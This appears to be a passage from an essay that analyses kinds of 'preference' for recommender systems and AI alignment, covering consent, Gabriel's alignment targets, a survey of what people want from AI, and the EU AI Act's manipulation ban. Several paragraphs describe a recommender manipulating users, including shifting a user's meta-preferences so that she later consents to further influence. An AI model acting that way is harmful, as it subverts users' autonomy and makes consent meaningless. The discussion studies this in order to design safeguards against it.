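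People also care how their preferences change. A man might be glad to acquire a taste for mushrooms at a cookery class, but furious if he acquired it because his flatmate had been hiding them in his dinner. Ashton and Franklin call this a preference-change preference. They contrast self-development, which people generally welcome, with manipulation, in which someone else deliberately changes a person's preferences without permission. In their view, manipulation need not be secret. A guilt trip, for example, often works even though most people can recognise it.

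### Asking permission first

Ashton and Franklin propose that a recommender that can predict how an item would change a user's preferences should ask for her consent before showing it. They compare this to film classification, which warns people what a film contains before they watch it. They also suggest telling users what the system has inferred about them. A user told that she apparently loves 1970s musicals could reply that she doesn't, and the system could treat the evenings she spent watching them as an anomaly.

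The second suggestion is fairly easy to carry out. The first is much harder than film classification, because a classifier describes what is in the film, which is the same for everybody, while the recommender would have to predict an effect on one person. A single clip will also hardly change anyone, so a student who watches fifty clips a night could reasonably agree to each of fifty requests and still object to the total effect after a year, like the man who kept turning up his pain device. Asking her about a whole plan would make more sense, such as three months of recommendations that will probably make her enjoy lectures less. The app should also ask at a sensible time, because a stressed student may agree at midnight to something she would refuse at breakfast.

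A deeper problem, which Ashton and Franklin raise themselves, is that a recommender could change a user's meta-preferences first and then get her consent honestly. Suppose the student wishes she enjoyed lectures more. For two months the app shows her cheerful clips about people who dropped out and got rich, and she stops wishing it. When the app then asks whether she minds becoming fonder of pranks, she says no and means it. Ashton and Franklin don't know how easily a system could do this.

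The app could also ask for consent to changes in her meta-preferences, but then it could influence her preferences about those, and there is no top level. It could use the meta-preferences she had when she joined, but then she could never change her mind. Asking which methods of influence she accepts is more promising, because she can rule out concealment and constant repetition without deciding in advance what she will like. But the app could gradually weaken that preference as well.

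A company can at least check whether its system is having such effects. Suppose it randomly gives 2,000 students the usual recommender and another 2,000 a version that doesn't learn from them. Six months later, 45 per cent of the first group and 60 per cent of the second say they would like to enjoy clips less. The standard error of the difference is about 1.6 percentage points, so a gap of 15 points is very unlikely to be chance. The gap would give the company or a regulator a reason to find out what the system had been showing the first group. It wouldn't prove manipulation, since that group may have been shown better clips.

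Consent therefore seems a good safeguard against changes that a company causes by accident, but it is a poor one against a system that is rewarded in training for obtaining consent.

### Motives, behaviours and outcomes

Luke Thorburn, Jonathan Stray and Pri Bengani separate motives, behaviours and outcomes. According to *What Does it Mean to Give Someone What They Want?* (2022), a notice from CHAI, an AI research centre at Berkeley, they argue that watching someone's choices can't tell us what she wants or what is best for her. The student's behaviour was watching clips for an hour. Her motive may have been to revise, or to forget about the exam. The outcome was whatever followed, such as five hours' sleep and no better grasp of the subject.

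*Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) supports the last distinction, pointing out that recommenders usually treat the item as the outcome, as if the user wanted the purchase or view itself. A parent choosing a camera may want action shots of children playing sport, and could probably describe those photographs more easily than the right shutter speed. A system that knows about cameras could use that description to find a suitable one.

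Outcomes are also useful because a designer can sometimes estimate them without settling what a preference is. In Uğurel and Yabe's simulation, recommending only outings that seemed worth the journey reduced the share of travellers left worse off by about 30 per cent compared with a standard method. This approach requires the system to estimate people's tastes and travel costs reasonably well, and someone to decide which outcomes count. A video app's makers could track sleep, exam marks or laughter, and the same evening might score well on one measure and badly on another.

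### Six possible targets

That decision is the subject of the list by Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*. An AI system could follow a person's:

- instructions, and do what she tells it to do;
- expressed intentions, and do what she meant;
- revealed preferences, and do what her behaviour suggests she prefers;
- informed or ideal preferences, and do what she would want if she were rational and informed;
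- interests, and do what is objectively best for her;
- values, and do what it morally ought to do, as she or her society defines this.

Gabriel finds a problem with each target that gives some reason to consider the next. Instructions can be followed too literally, as when King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and got it. Intentions can be foolish or cruel. Behaviour reveals little about what people prefer in rare situations such as emergencies. People may also have lowered their hopes to fit a life with few opportunities, so satisfying their preferences can perpetuate an injustice. A rational and well-informed person can still want to hurt someone, and stealing may be in a person's interest even though it is wrong.

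The later targets are usually harder to observe. Gabriel notes that an observer cannot infer informed preferences from behaviour without correcting for ignorance and poor reasoning. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used* (2024) makes this correction more specific by defining considered preferences as the choices people would make with adequate information, more options and enough self-control. We could test these conditions on the student one at a time, but someone still has to decide how much self-control is enough.

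Gabriel prefers principles based on values, partly because they can combine the other targets. For example, an assistant might follow instructions unless doing so would harm someone else. Since people disagree about morality, he thinks the main task is to find a fair way to choose the principles rather than to discover the true ones. Only two of his six targets are kinds of preference. People can use his list to help decide what a system should do, but not to determine whether the student preferred sleep.

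### Values above preferences

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, place values above preferences in a hierarchy. They illustrate this ordering with an earlier proposal to let people adapt a chatbot to their liking within the limits of their community's values and rules. For example, a user could choose a chatty tutor or a terse one, but not one that helps her cheat.

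The researchers' own study analysed the answers of 1,500 English-speaking online workers in 75 countries, who had described in a few sentences how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 per cent, and no other request exceeded 23 per cent. But people meant different things by truthfulness, as some wanted expert sources, some every side of an argument, and some unpopular views. Of those who mentioned human-like behaviour, 57 per cent asked for it and 33 per cent rejected it.

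These data don't test the hierarchy, because nobody had to give up something they liked to protect something they valued, and the researchers put politeness and enjoyment in the same list as equality. Some answers suggest two levels. One person wrote that AI should never recommend anything unfair or illegal, while others didn't want it to sound human or use abusive language unless somebody asked. The researchers did not count how often people drew this distinction.

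The study also offers rare evidence of preference-change preferences. Eighteen per cent of respondents opposed AI that influences its users, often because they wanted to make up their own minds. This figure probably overstates the objection to influence, because the category also included complaints about bias.

The researchers also checked 50 of the participants' conversations with chatbots. Twelve contained factual claims, and nine of those had at least one error. In two cases, the user picked the answer with the most mistakes. These users may not have known which answer was true, so their choices don't show that they preferred falsehood, or even that they valued truth less than style.

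### The midnight viewer, classified

The table applies each scheme to the student who watched clips instead of sleeping.

| Scheme | What it classifies | Evidence that would show it | What a designer would do differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking and meta-preference | Whether she enjoys the clips, and whether she is glad of it | Ratings while she watches, and a question the next morning | Offer to show fewer clips that she enjoys and regrets |
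| Preferences about future preferences | What she hopes to enjoy later | Asking what she would like to enjoy by the summer | Keep suggesting good short lectures, even if she skips some |
| Preference-change preferences | Which kinds of influence she accepts | Asking her about particular methods, such as reminders or hiding pranks | Use only the methods she accepts |
| Motives, behaviours, outcomes | Why she watched, what she did and what followed | Whether she stops on learning that clips won't help; her viewing record; her sleep and marks | Correct her mistake, and stop judging the app by minutes watched |
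| Gabriel's six targets | What the app should follow | Her settings, her plans, her informed choices, facts about her health, and moral argument | Unlock the app if following her instructions; perhaps keep it locked if following her interests |
| Values above preferences | Which limits should hold whatever she enjoys | Asking her and others which rules they would keep at some cost in enjoyment | Personalise the clips, but never present them as revision |

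Her case also shows the schemes' limits. Her enjoyment fell while she kept watching, so the clips may have been a guilty pleasure at the start of the hour and something she no longer liked at all by the end. None of the schemes determines how much her morning wish to sleep should count against her midnight wish to watch, so a designer who fills in every row still has to decide that.

### A legal test

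These distinctions can matter in European law. Article 5 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act bans certain manipulative systems, and a company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) argued in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* that the European Parliament's draft of June 2023 left a loophole in its ban on techniques that distort behaviour. A system might distort someone's preferences now but change her behaviour only much later, and so escape the ban. They wanted the law to cover distorting preferences too. Suppose an app spends a year making a seventeen-year-old fond of gambling videos. She can't legally bet until she turns eighteen, so during that year there may be no harmful decision to point to.

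The legislators did not add preferences to the rule. The final text still covers only systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, with the aim or effect of "materially distorting the behaviour" of a person or group. The distortion must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to one they would not otherwise have made. That decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

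The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* narrow the loophole. They describe subliminal techniques as ones that can influence behaviour while people remain unaware of the influence, how it works, or its effects on their decisions or on how they form values and opinions. Their explanation of impaired decisions also includes the forming of opinions and beliefs. The effects need not have fully appeared, and the timing of the harm doesn't matter as long as the harm is reasonably likely. A regulator could therefore act against the gambling app before its user placed a bet, if it could show that the app used a banned technique and that serious losses were likely to follow.

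A gap remains because the ban does not cover changes to someone's values or opinions without distorted behaviour and likely harm. If a year of heavy use leaves a viewer enjoying everything less but choosing as before, no decision has been distorted and the ban does not apply. The news reader who comes to dislike her neighbours' politics is a closer case. The app might be influencing her opinions without her noticing, but a regulator would still have to connect this to a harmful decision. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the threshold as high and calls the test about values and opinions highly subjective. The guidelines are also not binding. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

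Adding "preferences" to the Act would have created a different problem. Franklin and colleagues' 2023 paper keeps the broad 2022 definition, under which a truthful documentary about factory farming can change a preference, and so can a catchy tune. The scope of the bans would then depend on what counts as "distorting" a preference. The Commission says regulators should read the bans narrowly because the fines are so high, but that is hard to do with such a broad word. A law could more usefully name the change it aims to prevent, such as a false belief, a craving the person rejects, or a taste created by a method the person did not accept.

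### How many categories are worth having

There is a good case against splitting the term at all. Categories that nobody can measure separately only add words. A company that claims to track its users' motives, likings, meta-preferences and values may have only one viewing record under four labels. Even careful readers struggle to apply fine categories. In the study by Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, two people independently sorted a tenth of the answers, and their agreement was 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

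Richer questions also take more of users' time and effort. In *Who doesn't like dinosaurs?*, Schnabel, Ramos and Amershi investigate this trade-off for recommender systems. A person who opens an app to relax may not want to fill in a form about her second thoughts. Revealed preference is attractive partly because it requires no extra effort from her. Joe Edelman wants information about people's values that goes beyond their choices, but he thinks it should keep much of preference's detail, robustness and simplicity. Few of the categories here come close to that standard yet.

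A single broad word also helps the joint research that Franklin and colleagues call "preference science". If each field used its own term, a lawyer worried about manipulation might never find a psychologist's experiments on liking.

These objections are stronger against a long list than a short one. A distinction seems worth keeping if evidence could show one thing changing while the other stayed the same, and if someone would then act differently. By that test, a separate category for preferences about future preferences is hard to justify. Asking "Would you like to enjoy this less?" would tell a designer most of what they need to know about both the embarrassed soap-opera fan and the person who wants to stop. Interests, values and outcomes pass the test, but they are standards for judging what a system does, and calling them preferences causes confusion.

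Four things survive:

- **Ranking:** which option a person puts first when she understands what is on offer. A designer can offer her the choice after giving her the facts.
- **Liking:** how much she enjoys each option. It can fall across the board while her ranking stays the same, so a designer has to ask while she is watching.
- **Belief:** what she thinks an option is or will lead to. If she is wrong, the remedy is information, not different clips.
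- **Endorsement:** whether she is content to have a liking or a craving, and accepts the way she came to have it. A designer can ask about both parts when she is calm.

Wanting should be a fifth category when researchers can measure it separately, as they can in rats. The makers of a video app usually can't tell a craving from a habit or a mistake, so they should report what people did without claiming that they craved it. Mood doesn't need its own category, but designers should record it alongside the answers, because a ranking given under stress may not hold the next day.

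A company can use this list without asking users four questions after every clip. It could survey a small sample of them, as Agan and colleagues suggest. Researchers can keep using "preference" in the titles of their papers and conferences, where a broad word helps people find each other, and name specifically what they measured when they report a result.
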